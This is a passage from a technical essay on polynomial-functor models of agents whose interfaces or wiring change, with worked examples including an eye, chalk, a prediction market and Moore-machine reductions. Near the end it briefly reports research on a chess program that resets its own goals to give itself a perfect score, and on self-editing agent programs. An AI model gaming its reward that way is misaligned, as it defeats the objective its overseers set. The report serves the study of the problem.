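The eye passes test 1 if moving to a different term of the same polynomial counts as a change of interface. In *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, Spivak is stricter and calls a box's interface fixed as long as its polynomial stays the same. In *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022), the interface is the boundary between a system and its environment, and the system affects the environment by changing the interface's configuration. This view also makes the change look modest, because closing an eye is then something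 a system does with its boundary, like waving an arm.

Test 2 is harder to apply. The eye's own update can cause the change, since in the third row of its table the lid reopens without any outside signal. But the table lists only what happens after each input, not what is responsible for the change.

To see how little the table reveals, keep the interface and the two states and vary only the next states. There are two choices for each of the three rows, which gives eight machines. Four of them are enough to make the point:

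| Machine | After dim light | After bright light | After a tick while shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking eye | open | closed | open |
| Sensor that bright light destroys | open | closed | closed |
| Shutter on a timer | closed | closed | open |
| Sensor that wears out after one reading | closed | closed | closed |

The entry for bright light is the same in the rows for the blinking eye and the first sensor, even though the eye is protecting itself and the sensor is breaking. The two differ only in what happens afterwards. Recovery is a poor guide to agency, because a bent spring also recovers and a person may decide to do something that can't be undone.

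We can tell from the table whether the input made a difference to a change, but this doesn't settle whether the agent acted or the environment forced the change. Suppose we call a change the agent's own whenever it would have happened whatever the input. This rule gives the right answer for the timer, which closes in any light. But it also counts the worn-out sensor as having closed itself, although wear is hardly something the sensor does. And it gives the wrong answer for a person who sees something gruesome and decides to look away, because that decision depends on what the person saw.

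In the proposal that describes Lineland, Spivak lists these as examples of the same kind of interaction: a person choosing when to open their eyes, and a material whose bonds break under too much force. The definition is meant to be broad enough to cover both, so it is unsurprising that it does not distinguish changes a system chooses from changes forced on it.

A more detailed model can recover part of the distinction. The 2015 theory first considers an eye that works out for itself when to shut, and then prefers to give that job to a separate box for the pons, a part of the brainstem that mediates the blink reflex. One reason is biological, since a real eye leaves this computation to the brain. Another is practical, since a modeller can then alter the reflex without rewriting the eye. The pons receives the nerve cells' outputs, and if their average is above a threshold it signals the eye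 to shut. (A resting cell shows 1 in this model, so the rule as stated would shut the eye in the dark, and one of the two signs has to be reversed.)

The eye needs an extra input port for the signal from the pons, and this port must remain when the lid is down so that the eye can receive the instruction to reopen. With two levels of light and two instructions, the eye's interface becomes y^4 + y^2, where y^4 represents the four combinations of light and instruction when the eye is open, and y^2 represents the two instructions when it is shut. A hand pressing on the lid would need its own port, so that the model could represent a lid closed by a hand differently from one closed by the pons.

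Even then, the modeller has to draw the boundary before applying test 2. If the system is only the eyeball, the environment causes a blink, but if the system also includes the pons, the system causes it.

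## Can rewiring move part of the world into the agent?

A system can change by moving to another position of its interface, as the eye does, but several systems can also change how they connect to one another. This second kind of change looks closer to what test 3 requires, that something pass from the environment to the agent. For instance, a person who picks up a piece of chalk from the floor gains control of it. Whether the chalk becomes part of the person in a polynomial model depends on what changing the connections does in that model. This is easy to check in a case with only eight combinations.

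### A company with two suppliers

In *Poly*, Spivak describes a company that buys widgets from either of two suppliers and may switch between them at any time. Let W be the set of possible widgets. Each supplier has the interface Wy, because it sends out a widget and receives only the passing of time. The company has the interface 2y^W. Its two positions are "supplier 1" and "supplier 2", and in both it receives a widget. The three form a closed system, so the interaction pattern is a map

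2y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy → y.

Suppose that widgets come in two kinds, sound and faulty. The product on the left is then 8y^2. It has eight positions, one for each combination of the company's choice and the two widgets sent, and two directions at each, so there are 2^8 = 256 maps to y. The one Spivak intends gives the company whatever its chosen supplier sent:

| Supplier 1 sends | Supplier 2 sends | Company receives if it chose supplier 1 | Company receives if it chose supplier 2 |
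|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | sound | sound |
| sound | faulty | sound | faulty |
| faulty | sound | faulty | sound |
| faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |

If the company switches suppliers overnight, a diagram of Monday's deliveries has a wire from the first supplier and a diagram of Tuesday's has a wire from the second, but the same table covers both days. The company's choice selects a column without changing the table, just as turning an amplifier's dial selects the radio or the turntable without rebuilding the amplifier. Changing the map would mean replacing this table with another of the 256, and nothing the company does can cause that.

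The switch also fails test 3. Both suppliers stay outside the company whichever one it chooses. Their only input is the passing of time, so neither learns of the choice. The switch changes only which signal crosses the company's boundary.

Other examples in this literature also use a single map to cover every arrangement, connected or not, but treat disconnected systems differently. When a person bolts two units of a machine together, one unit starts to receive elements of some set X from the other. In *Poly*, the receiving unit always has an input for X, and the interaction pattern supplies a default value while the units are apart. Niu and Spivak instead give the unit a "separated" position that lacks this input. In one of their exercises, two robots receive each other's signals only within a certain distance, and the outer interface y^{[0,5]} lets an outsider set that distance anywhere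 from 0 to 5.

### Picking up the chalk

Niu and Spivak's example of a person picking up chalk is the hardest case for the view that rewiring moves nothing across a boundary, because their model explicitly records whether the chalk is in the person's possession. Let H be the set of heights, down and up, and let P be the set of finger pressures, pressed and unpressed. The two interfaces are

You = HPy^H

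Chalk = {out}Hy^P + {in}Hy^{HP}.

The person shows a hand height and a pressure, and always receives the chalk's height. The chalk shows its own height and whether it is out of the person's possession or in it. When out, it can receive only a pressure. When in, it can receive a height as well. In numbers, You is 4y^2 and Chalk is 2y^2 + 2y^4, so their parallel product is 8y^4 + 8y^8. The interaction pattern is a map from this product to y, and it supplies one direction for each of the 16 positions:

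| Chalk | Heights of hand and chalk | Person receives | Chalk receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| out | the same | the chalk's height | the hand's pressure |
| out | different | the chalk's height | "unpressed" |
| in | either | the chalk's height | the hand's height and pressure |

The chalk's own update then works as follows:

- If it is out and receives "unpressed", it falls, so its next state is (out, down).
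- If it is out and receives "pressed", it comes into the person's possession at its present height.
- If it is in, it moves to the height it receives, and it stays in if the hand is pressing and comes out if not.

For example, the person could cycle through four states: reach, grip, lift and release. The chalk starts on the floor.

| Step | Hand | Chalk | Chalk receives | Chalk's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
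| 1. Reach | down, unpressed | out, down | unpressed | out, down |
| 2. Grip | down, pressed | out, down | pressed | in, down |
| 3. Lift | up, pressed | in, down | up, pressed | in, up |
| 4. Release | up, unpressed | in, up | up, unpressed | out, up |
| 5. Reach | down, unpressed | out, up | unpressed | out, down |

The person grips the chalk at step 2 and possesses it from step 3 until the release takes effect at step 5. The hand is already up at step 3, and the chalk follows one step later. At step 5 the chalk is out of the person's possession but still in the air, and it has landed by the next grip.

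Over these five steps, the number of directions available to the chalk goes from two to four and back to two, while the person always has two. Picking up the chalk therefore changes the chalk's interface but not the person's. By test 1, the person in this model has not changed, although the person is the agent whose boundary was supposed to move.

Possession is also recorded only in the chalk's state, which is a pair made from {out, in} and H. Niu and Spivak's solution for the person's behaviour happens to show this. It uses three states because it combines the reach and the grip: the hand is down and pressed, then up and pressed, then up and unpressed. With the chalk's rules as given, this hand lifts the chalk only on every second pass. On the other passes it closes at floor level while the chalk is still in the air, and then rises empty. In both successful and empty lifts, the hand is up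 and pressed and the person receives "down", in the first case because the chalk has yet to follow and in the second because it has just landed. The person's state, output and input are identical in the two cases, and only the chalk's state differs.

Test 3 requires something to pass from the environment to the agent, and the model doesn't show this happening. The label "in" suggests it, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the label. If we renamed the two conditions "loose" and "attached", every row of the tables would stay the same, and the model would describe a magnet picking up a nail equally well. The model does show the pattern Niu and Spivak describe, in which one system can engage with another and control its behaviour only while engaged, but a system can control something without including it.

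The person and the chalk have symmetric roles, so nothing in the mathematics makes the person the agent. Niu and Spivak prove that a map closing off two interfaces amounts to a pair of functions. One assigns to each position of the chalk a rule that supplies the person's inputs, and the other assigns to each position of the person a rule that supplies the chalk's inputs. We could equally call the chalk the agent and describe the same events by saying that it acquires a hand.

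### Which box contains the chalk?

A defender of the model might answer that we haven't drawn the agent yet. Perhaps the agent should be an outer box, with its own interface, around the person and the chalk for as long as the person is holding the chalk.

The obvious attempt is to keep only the part of the chalk's interface that applies while the person holds it, {in}Hy^{HP}, and to look for a map

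You ⊗ {in}Hy^{HP} → q

to some outer interface q. Such maps exist. The trouble comes when the hand opens. The chalk's next state is then "out" at some height, and a system on {in}Hy^{HP} must assign each of its states a position of that polynomial, which has no position called "out". The restricted box can therefore hold only chalk that nobody ever drops. To allow for dropping it, the outer box has to enclose the whole interface Chalk, and then it encloses the chalk on the floor as well.

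With a third box in the room, say a blackboard with interface Board, there are two ways to group the chalk:

- With the person: You ⊗ Chalk → q, followed by q ⊗ Board → y.
- With the blackboard: Chalk ⊗ Board → r, followed by You ⊗ r → y.

The first grouping puts the chalk in the agent's box at every step, even when it lies on the floor, while the second puts it in the environment's box at every step, even when the person is holding it. Any map from You ⊗ Chalk ⊗ Board to y can be split either way, by taking q to be You ⊗ Chalk for the first grouping and r to be Chalk ⊗ Board for the second. The person, chalk and blackboard go through the same states under both groupings. Which boxes lie inside the outer box is therefore a fact about the diagram that the dynamics neither determine nor change.

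People who use wiring diagrams generally treat the grouping of boxes as a convenience. In *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories*, Shapiro and Spivak (2022) write that one typically chooses the groupings to create new abstractions, as in logic circuits. Their paper lets the wiring change, but not the nesting of the boxes.

Niu and Spivak give an example in which two parts stay inside one box after they stop being attached, the reverse of the held chalk, which is attached to the hand but outside the person's box. Two connected boxes are pulled from outside, one from the left and one from the right, and each passes the pull it last received on to the other. If the two forces they exchange add up to 100 or more, the connection breaks permanently. Suppose both forces start at zero and the outside pulls are 30 and 40. At the next step the boxes exchange 30 and 40, which add up to 70, so the connection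 holds. If the outside pulls are then 60 and 50, the boxes exchange those forces at the following step, and the connection breaks because they add up to 110. Each box then loses an input, since it no longer receives a force from its neighbour. The outer interface is y^{F×F} both before and after the break, where F is the set of forces. It has only one position, so an outsider can't see from it that anything has broken, and the two fragments remain inside a single outer box however far apart they drift.

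An observer could use the dynamics to place the boundary. While the person holds the chalk, the chalk's next state depends only on the hand. The observer could adopt the rule that anything dependent on the hand in this way is part of the person, then check each step of the run to see when the chalk joins and leaves. That might meet the weaker version of test 5, since the dynamics would then determine where the boundary lies. But the rule would be an addition to the polynomial model, and applying it would not move any box in the diagram.

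### An outer box with changing ports

The best reply on behalf of polynomials is that an outer interface need not be as uniform as y^{F×F}. It can have several positions with different directions, and the positions of the inner boxes can determine which one applies. Niu and Spivak model two bodies that accelerate toward each other, inside the outer interface

{go}y + {stop}.

The pair is at "go" while the bodies are in different places, and it can then receive the passing of time. If they meet, the pair moves to "stop", which has no directions, and everything halts. Which term applies depends on the two bodies' locations together.

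The same device gives the person with the chalk an interface that changes on gripping. Suppose that chalk in the hand can pick up the texture of the blackboard, rough or smooth. We add this input to the chalk's "in" positions and leave its "out" positions alone. The outer interface for the person and the chalk together can then be

{holding}y^2 + {empty}y,

where the map sends "in" to "holding" and "out" to "empty". An empty-handed person receives only the passing of time from outside, and a person holding chalk receives a texture. (The outputs could change too, for example by adding a position for each mark the person might make.) This is the eye's polynomial, y^2 + y, with new labels, and picking up the chalk has become formally the same as opening an eye.

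The pair passes test 1 because its inputs change, and test 2 because the hand's own activity causes the change. The reply also fits how tools work, since a person with a stick or a piece of chalk can be affected by things that couldn't affect them before. The reply would succeed if a boundary were only a list of the signals that can cross it.

The reply doesn't capture a change in whether the chalk belongs to the agent. The chalk lies inside the outer box in both positions, and "empty" means only that the box has closed the port leading to it. If somebody else steps on the dropped chalk, the footstep must enter as a direction of the outer box, as must anything that reaches an inner box from outside. So either the outer interface has no direction for the footstep, and nobody else can affect the chalk, or it has one, and the footstep counts as an input to the person across the room. Allowing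 for every object the person might pick up would require an outer box around all of them, and most of the classroom would then belong to the agent from the start.

*Polynomial Life* (St. Clere Smithe, 2022) describes action in a way that is more favourable to a moving boundary. One system acts on another by coupling part of its own boundary to the other, which changes the shape of the composite. Gripping the chalk fits this description. But the composite consists of both systems before and after the coupling, so again the coupling changes only its shape, not which systems belong to it.

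### Cells that vote on their neighbours

With more boxes, the connections can change more. In an ordinary cellular automaton, each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of a fixed set of neighbours. Niu and Spivak generalise this by letting the cells jointly determine their neighbours. Each cell v has two states, which it outputs as its positions, and a fixed number n(v) of neighbours, so its interface is 2y^{2^{n(v)}}. At each step, a chosen rule picks the n(v) neighbours of v based on the current states of all the cells, and v receives those neighbours' current states.

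A small example has three cells, A, B and C, each with one neighbour. Niu and Spivak say that one cell may settle the vote alone, and here A does. If A is 1, A receives B's state, B receives C's, and C receives A's. If A is 0, the connections are reversed. Each cell copies the state it receives.

| Step | A | B | C | A receives from | B receives from | C receives from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
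| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B | C | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B | C | A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C | A | B |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B | C | A |

From step 2 onward the network alternates between two states, and every connection reverses at each step. If we call A the agent, it determines at each step which of the other cells can affect it, which is more than the person with the chalk could do. Yet the whole arrangement is still one map from 8y^8 to y, whose table has eight rows that never change. The set of cells and the number of inputs each cell has are also fixed. We could instead call A and B together the agent, but no vote can add C to that agent or remove B from it.

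### Wiring with a memory

In all the examples so far, the connections depend only on what the boxes currently show. A more flexible approach gives the wiring its own state, which can depend on everything that has happened. Spivak (2021) introduced this idea by describing an officer in charge of an organisation, who sees what the employees do and how the outside world responds, and then rearranges who reports to whom. Shapiro and Spivak develop it into a general theory and call the setting for these dynamic organisations Org.

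Let p be the parallel product of the inner interfaces and q the outer interface. A dynamic organisation from p to q consists of a set S of states and two functions:

- an action, which assigns to each state s an interaction pattern from p to q;
- an update, which takes the state s, the positions shown by the inner boxes and the direction received by the outer box, and gives the next state.

The state stores only how the boxes are connected, not what is inside any of them. If there is just one state, the connections never change, and we have an ordinary interaction pattern.

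The example of the two suppliers fits this scheme with a small change. Suppose the company has the interface y^W, which has a single position, so the company can no longer choose its supplier. The organisation has two states, one for each supplier, and its update switches between them whenever the company receives a faulty widget. The state of the wiring now determines the supplier, instead of the company's position, so the supplier can change without the company doing anything.

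Shapiro and Spivak's main worked case, besides the training of neural networks, is a simplified prediction market. It has no prices or trades. Each trader announces a probability for every possible outcome, and the market combines these guesses according to how much it trusts each trader. (In slides for a talk, *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, Spivak (2023) also calls this trust "wealth".) If X is the set of outcomes, a trader's interface is

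Δ⁺y^X,

where Δ⁺ is the set of ways to assign the outcomes probabilities that are all above zero and add up to 1. A trader's position is a guess, and the direction it receives is the outcome that actually occurs. The market as a whole has the same interface.

The state of the organisation is a list of trust levels μ₁, μ₂ and so on, one for each trader, which are also above zero and add up to 1. Write γᵢ(x) for the probability that trader i gives to outcome x. The action makes the market's guess the weighted average

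μ₁γ₁(x) + μ₂γ₂(x) + …

and reports the true outcome to every trader. Once outcome x has occurred, the update replaces the trust in trader i with

μᵢγᵢ(x) / (μ₁γ₁(x) + μ₂γ₂(x) + …).

This is Bayes' rule. Trust grows for traders who gave the outcome a higher probability than the market did, and shrinks for those who gave it a lower one.

Suppose that two traders, Ada and Ben, forecast whether it will rain. All the numbers here are invented.

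| Day | Trust in Ada | Trust in Ben | Ada's chance of rain | Ben's chance of rain | Market's chance of rain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | rain |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | dry |
| 3 | 8/15 | 7/15 | | | | |

On the first day the market's guess is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. It rains, so trust in Ada rises to 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and trust in Ben falls to 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. If both repeated their first guesses on the second day, the market's guess would be about 0.67 instead of 0.6, because Ada's guess carries more weight. The second day is dry. Ada gave that a probability of 0.4 and Ben gave it 0.7, so Ben recovers some trust.

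What flows through this market changes its connections, so the interaction pattern can differ every day. The boxes stay the same, and each trader keeps the interface Δ⁺y^X. The update takes trust levels for two traders and returns new levels for the same two, so no trader can join. No trader can fully leave either, because every guess gives every outcome a positive probability, which keeps each trader's trust above zero. Similarly, training a neural network changes the values of its parameters but not their number.

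Spivak later made this limitation the starting point for polynomial trees, which are meant to let the interfaces change too. According to Spivak, dynamic organisations cannot capture cases such as a neuron dying, a sensor losing a channel or an organism gaining a prosthetic limb.

The market also shows precisely how little the grouping of boxes matters to the dynamics. Because a market has the same interface as a trader, it can act as one trader in a larger market. Suppose Ada and Ben's market, in its state on the first day, joins a third trader, Cleo, in a larger market that starts with a trust of 0.6 in the pair and 0.4 in Cleo. The pair jointly gives rain a probability of 0.6, Cleo gives it 0.5, and it rains. Trust in the pair becomes 0.36/0.56 = 9/14. Ada holds two thirds of that, which is 3/7.

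If we erase the inner box and let all three trade directly in the larger market, Ada and Ben each start with a trust of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After the rain, Ada's trust is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12 + 0.20), which is again 3/7. Shapiro and Spivak prove that the two calculations agree for any number of traders and any nesting. This supports their aim of showing that markets compose well. It also means that no one can tell from the traders' guesses, the outcomes and the trust levels whether Ada and Ben form a unit.

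Niu and Spivak show that a system which selects interaction patterns for other systems is equivalent to one more participant in a larger, fixed pattern, so even the evolving pattern can be made fixed by adding a participant. For the market, this would be a bookkeeper whose position is the current list of trust levels. A single map takes the bookkeeper's list and the traders' guesses to the market's forecast. When the outcome arrives, the same map sends the outcome to the traders and the new list to the bookkeeper.

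## Does listing the possible modes in advance reduce self-modification to a fixed machine?

A bookkeeper can turn the prediction market's changing connections into one fixed pattern. A similar construction turns almost any system with a changing interface into an ordinary Moore machine, which accepts the same set of inputs at every step. A critic could conclude that polynomials only redescribe fixed machines, and that an agent modelled with a polynomial never modifies itself. Whether this follows depends on what the conversion loses and on whether a fixed machine can modify itself.

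To define a system S → p(S), an author must settle everything in this table before the system takes its first step:

| What the author fixes | Symbol | In the blinking eye |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | p(1) | open, shut |
| Directions at each position | p[i] | dim and bright when open, tick when shut |
| States | S | open, closed |
| Position shown by each state | readout | the open state shows "open", the closed state shows "shut" |
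| Next state for each state and direction | update | dim light keeps the eye open, bright light closes it, a tick reopens it |

While the system runs, only its state changes. No step can add a state, a position or a direction, and the update rule never changes.

### Turning the system into a Moore machine

The following reduction is original to this reference, although the map it uses is not new. Suppose every position of p has at least one direction, and let

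A = Π p[i],

the product of all the sets of directions. An element of A is a list that names one direction for every position. For the eye, A has 2 × 1 = 2 elements: "dim if open, tick if shut" and "bright if open, tick if shut".

There is then a map

p → p(1)y^A.

The map's forward part leaves every position unchanged. Its backward part, at position i, takes a list and returns the entry for i. Composing Sy^S → p with this map gives a map Sy^S → p(1)y^A, which is a Moore machine with the same states and outputs. Niu and Spivak call a map used in this way a wrapper, because outsiders can now operate the system only through the new interface.

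*A reference for categorical structures on Poly* (2022) gives the correspondence underlying the map. The correspondence pairs each polynomial p with two sets, p(1) and the set Γ(p) of all maps from p to y. A map to y picks one direction for each position, so Γ(p) is the same set as A. Each input to the Moore machine is therefore a complete rule for closing the system off for one step.

The eye's interface y^2 + y becomes 2y^2, and the blinking eye becomes this machine:

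| State | Output | Next state after "dim if open, tick if shut" | Next state after "bright if open, tick if shut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | closed |
| closed | shut | open | open |

Given the same light, this machine passes through the same states as the original eye. The only difference is that light now reaches the eye when it is shut, but has no effect because both entries in the bottom row are "open".

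The set A is usually much larger than necessary. The robot on the seven-by-seven grid has the interface 25y^9 + 20y^6 + 4y^4, so A has 9^25 × 6^20 × 4^4 elements, which is more than 10^41. Each element is a list of 49 instructions, one for every square. Nine inputs would be enough, one for each possible move, but that would require deciding what "left" does to a robot already at the left edge. The product avoids such decisions by including every combination of instructions.

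### Systems that halt

The reduction fails if some position has no directions, because a list in A must include a direction for every position. The coin jar has the interface y^4 + 1, so A has 4 × 0 = 0 elements. The map to p(1)y^A still exists, but the resulting machine has no inputs in any position and can't take a step. No other set of inputs would help, since every input would have to include a direction for the closed jar, which has none.

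The smallest repair gives the closed jar a single direction, "time passes", which leaves its state unchanged. The interface becomes y^4 + y, which reduces to 2y^4. Niu and Spivak, in one of their exercises, add a do-nothing direction to every position so that a system need not receive a signal at each step. That would make the jar's interface y^5 + y, which reduces to 2y^5.

Both repairs replace a system that halts with one that idles, and this can change what the system computes. For example, an automaton with interface y^2 + 1 might read the letters a and b and halt in the position "accept" as soon as it has read a b. We count a word as accepted if the machine shows "accept" after reading all of it. This automaton accepts "aab" but cannot read "aaba", because it halts before the last letter. After the simpler repair, the corresponding Moore machine can read "aaba" and still shows "accept"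 at the end. The original therefore accepts only words whose single b comes last, while the repaired machine accepts every word containing a b.

The repair also keeps neighbouring systems from freezing when the jar closes. An agent that can permanently end its own operation is therefore not equivalent to a Moore machine, though one that only ignores further input is.

### What the Moore machine leaves out

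Where the reduction works, it loses no behaviour, provided we keep a record of p. For each direction at a given position, we can choose a list in A whose entry at that position is that direction. These choices define a map from p(1)y^A back to p. Going from p to p(1)y^A and back leaves every position and direction unchanged, so it restores the original system exactly.

The interface no longer records which inputs are meaningful at which times. The expression 2y^2, for example, does not show that light makes no difference to a shut eye. Finding that out requires looking at the system's internal update, and even the update does not show whether the lid keeps the light out or the light gets in and has no effect.

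The new interface, 2y^2, also gives weaker guarantees. Suppose a system has the two states of the blinking eye, one showing "open" and the other "shut". There are eight such systems with the interface y^2 + y and sixteen with 2y^2, eight of which respond to light while shut. Someone who knows only that the interface is y^2 + y can rule out those eight.

Connecting systems also takes more work. In the first section, four patterns connected the eye to a lamp and closed off the pair. With 2y^2 as the eye's interface there are 2^4 = 16, because whoever writes the pattern must also choose what light to send to the eye when it is shut. If the eye ignores that light, the 16 patterns have only four distinct effects.

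With two eyes, the result even depends on whether the reduction happens before or after they are placed side by side. Reducing each eye first gives 2y^2 ⊗ 2y^2 = 4y^4. Placing them side by side first gives y^4 + 2y^2 + y, which has 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 lists and so reduces to 4y^16. The additional inputs are rules under which the light reaching one eye depends on whether the other is open. *A reference for categorical structures on Poly* gives the general formula for the number of lists for p ⊗ q, which is the number for p raised to the number of positions of q, multiplied by the number for q raised to the number of positions of p. Here the formula gives 2^2 × 2^2 = 16.

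These losses are good reasons for a modeller to prefer polynomials, but they concern what an interface reveals. They don't show that a changing interface lets a system do anything new, since a Moore machine can do whatever the original system does, apart from halting.

### Can a fixed machine modify itself?

The critic's argument has three premises:

- Real self-modification can give an agent an interface that nobody specified.
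- Every interface of a system S → p(S) is a term of p, and the author specified p.
- If an author has specified every possible interface, the model cannot represent an agent that acquires an unspecified one.

Together they imply that polynomials leave out some real self-modification, but not that polynomials leave out all of it, because some agents modify themselves in ways that someone did specify. For example, the robot swaps one gripper for another from its designers' list, and a polynomial with one term for each gripper describes its changing inputs and outputs well.

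The premise about p depends on what "specified" means. An author can specify a set by a rule without listing its members. For example, *A reference for categorical structures on Poly* uses the polynomial

y^0 + y^1 + y^2 + y^3 + …,

which has one term for each natural number. Leave out y^0 and consider a system whose state is a number n. It shows the position n, accepts any of the inputs 1 to n, and adds whatever input it receives to n. If it starts at 1, it has only one possible input at first, but after ten steps it may have as many as 1,024. The author wrote a single rule and never had to think about the interface with 1,024 inputs. (No finite set of inputs would be large enough for an equivalent Moore machine, although the original never has more than finitely many at once.)

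An author may also be unable to tell which of the specified interfaces will ever occur. Suppose a system with the interface y^2 + y runs a computer program while shut and opens if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. So the author can write down the whole system without knowing whether it will ever open.

The agent inside the model may know even less. The three-state sleeper, for instance, has no representation of its own positions. An agent could acquire an input it could not have anticipated, even though the model's author wrote that input down.

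An author who specifies every interface in a model can still use a term of p to represent one that nobody in the modelled world planned. The remaining premise, that this is impossible, rests on confusing the model's author with someone in that world. A weather model has a fixed range of possible temperatures, but nobody infers that someone drew up a list of temperatures for the actual atmosphere.

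The premise would also rule out self-modifying computer programs. A program can overwrite its own instructions while it runs, but the processor's instruction set stays the same. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible contents, and the instruction set determines how the contents change at each step, so the processor and memory together form a fixed machine. The program still modifies itself, because it is only part of the memory's contents and that part changes, even though the rule for the whole machine does not.

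### Changing the rule behind fixed channels

The blinking eye's inputs change while its update rule stays the same. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the reverse, an agent that can change its policy but has fixed, finite sets of actions it can take in the world and percepts it can receive. At each step the agent picks an action and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. A fixed interpreter turns these names, which could be strings of computer code, into policies.

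This agent can replace its entire way of making decisions, but it can't gain a new action in the world or a new kind of percept, so it fails test 1 if the boundary lies at its channels. It is also easy to write as a Moore machine. Its state is the current policy's name and the history so far, its output is the action in the world, and its input is the percept.

Fixing the set of names also prevents the agent from adopting some policies. A policy can respond in at least two ways to each name that appears in its history, so if there are N names, there are at least 2^N policies. Since 2^N is greater than N, even when N is infinite, some policies have no name.

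The agent's self-modifications matter even though it is equivalent to a fixed machine. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that foresee the effects of changing their policy or goals with agents that ignore these effects. Their example is a chess program that finds a command for resetting its goals and gives itself a perfect score from then on. They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its present goals. Treating the agent as one large Moore machine would hide the difference between its present goals and the goals it would have later.

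*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a program edit the procedure that improves it. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, could rewrite its own code but couldn't edit the handcrafted step that decided what to improve. If another program improved that step, something would still have to improve that program. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the part that performs tasks and the part that edits code into one Python program, so the editing part can also rewrite itself. In their experiments, such programs developed persistent memory and ways to track their own performance, which helped them produce better successors.

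These experiments kept some things fixed, including the underlying language model, the distribution of tasks and the method of evaluation. The main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing which programs to modify next. Zhang and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify the evaluation method and this rule too. No one needed to list the possible improvements to the programs. The definition of Python already allowed a program with persistent memory, much as the rule for the growing system allowed an interface with 1,024 inputs.

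### Possibilities that nobody can state beforehand

The critic can make the stronger claim that, for living things, no one can state the possibilities in advance, even by a rule. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue this for evolution in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. In physics, one first chooses the quantities that matter, such as position and momentum. Their possible combinations of values make up a phase space, and the laws of motion determine a path through it. In evolution, according to Longo and colleagues, the quantities that matter are organs and functions, and new ones keep appearing, so the phase space itself changes.

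Their main example is the swim bladder, which fish use to float at a steady depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Once water got into a lung, the fish had a sac of air and water that could take on the new function of controlling buoyancy. The swim bladder then created a place where a worm or bacterium might evolve to live. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name every new use that parts of the human body might evolve over the next three million years. They answer no, because no one could list all the environments involved, know that the list was complete, or say beforehand which features would matter.

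Longo and colleagues also consider a case that closely resembles a polynomial. In some physical systems the number of particles varies, and with n particles the phase space has 6n dimensions. They see no difficulty here, since any new particle will be of a known kind with known possible states. They would presumably say the same of the eye, whose available inputs vary but come from known alternatives. They claim that in evolution the alternatives themselves are unknown. They call this the "co-constitution of new interfaces", by which they mean new functions and organs.

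Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, turn the claim into an argument against set theory, and so against any model whose positions and directions form sets. Their argument concerns affordances, the possible uses of one thing to accomplish another. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection in 1265. They argue that the number of uses is indefinite, that the uses have no natural order, and that one can't deduce a new use from the old ones. For instance, one can't deduce that the corners of an engine block can crack coconuts from knowing that the block makes a good paperweight.

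They then appeal to the axiom of extensionality, which states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. No one can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block, so they conclude that the axiom fails and that the uses do not form a set. They also argue that the axiom of choice fails because it requires an ordering, and that without set theory there are no numbers or equations for deducing how life will evolve. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the conclusion and adds that physics alone cannot explain the evolving biosphere.

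Unprovability is a weak reason to conclude that a collection is not a set. Under extensionality, two sets are the same if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can prove that they do. For example, the programs that eventually finish form a set in ordinary mathematics, even though no general method can decide which programs belong to it. Similarly, the axiom of choice implies only that an ordering exists, not that it is natural or useful.

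A better argument would start from what counts as one use. If nothing settles whether prising the lid off a tin of paint is the same use of a screwdriver as prising the lid off a crate, then uses are not definite objects, and there may be no fact about which set they form. A modeller can stipulate the categories, but they may leave out a distinction that later becomes important. This conclusion is weaker, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of an organism's future interfaces.

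### Replies to the argument

Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a sufficiently detailed description of the universe would include the evolution of life as a very rare path. They reply that a heart's existence depends on what it does for the whole organism, so a description that starts from the smallest parts will not reveal what matters. They also consider the objection that an approximate theory might be enough, and reply that without a known set of possibilities one can't assign probabilities or estimate the size of the error.

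In the published peer reviews of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one reviewer argued that the limits apply only to mathematics that manipulates symbols without regard to their meaning, and recommended category theory as a way around them. Kauffman and Roli made this restriction explicit, and their article allows that people may invent suitable new kinds of mathematics. Polynomial functors belong to category theory, but that alone would not exempt them from the limits, because each has a set of positions and a set of directions at each position.

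The other reviewer asked whether the limit lies in human knowledge or in the world. If an organism has N molecules, its 3N degrees of freedom might already define a phase space, though one far too large to use. Kauffman and Roli answered that the limit lies in the world, because possibilities are in the world. Yet when their article discusses Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and position, they say they mean what is impossible for humans. If the limit is human, a polynomial with a position for every arrangement of molecules could exist even though nobody could write it out, but if the limit lies in the world, there may be no such polynomial.

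Rosinger (2009) was harsher about an earlier paper by Kauffman, doubting that such a loose way of building theories could ever give the precision needed to design an aeroplane. Rosinger suggested using mathematics that permits self-reference and contradiction.

The molecular description is the most useful reply for a defender of polynomials, but Longo and colleagues point out that physicists choose a phase space to suit their question. The early study of gases, for example, used pressure, volume and temperature and ignored the particles. A complete list of molecular arrangements would not show which of them contain a swim bladder, let alone what the bladder is for. Polynomials have the same limit, since they don't record what their directions mean.

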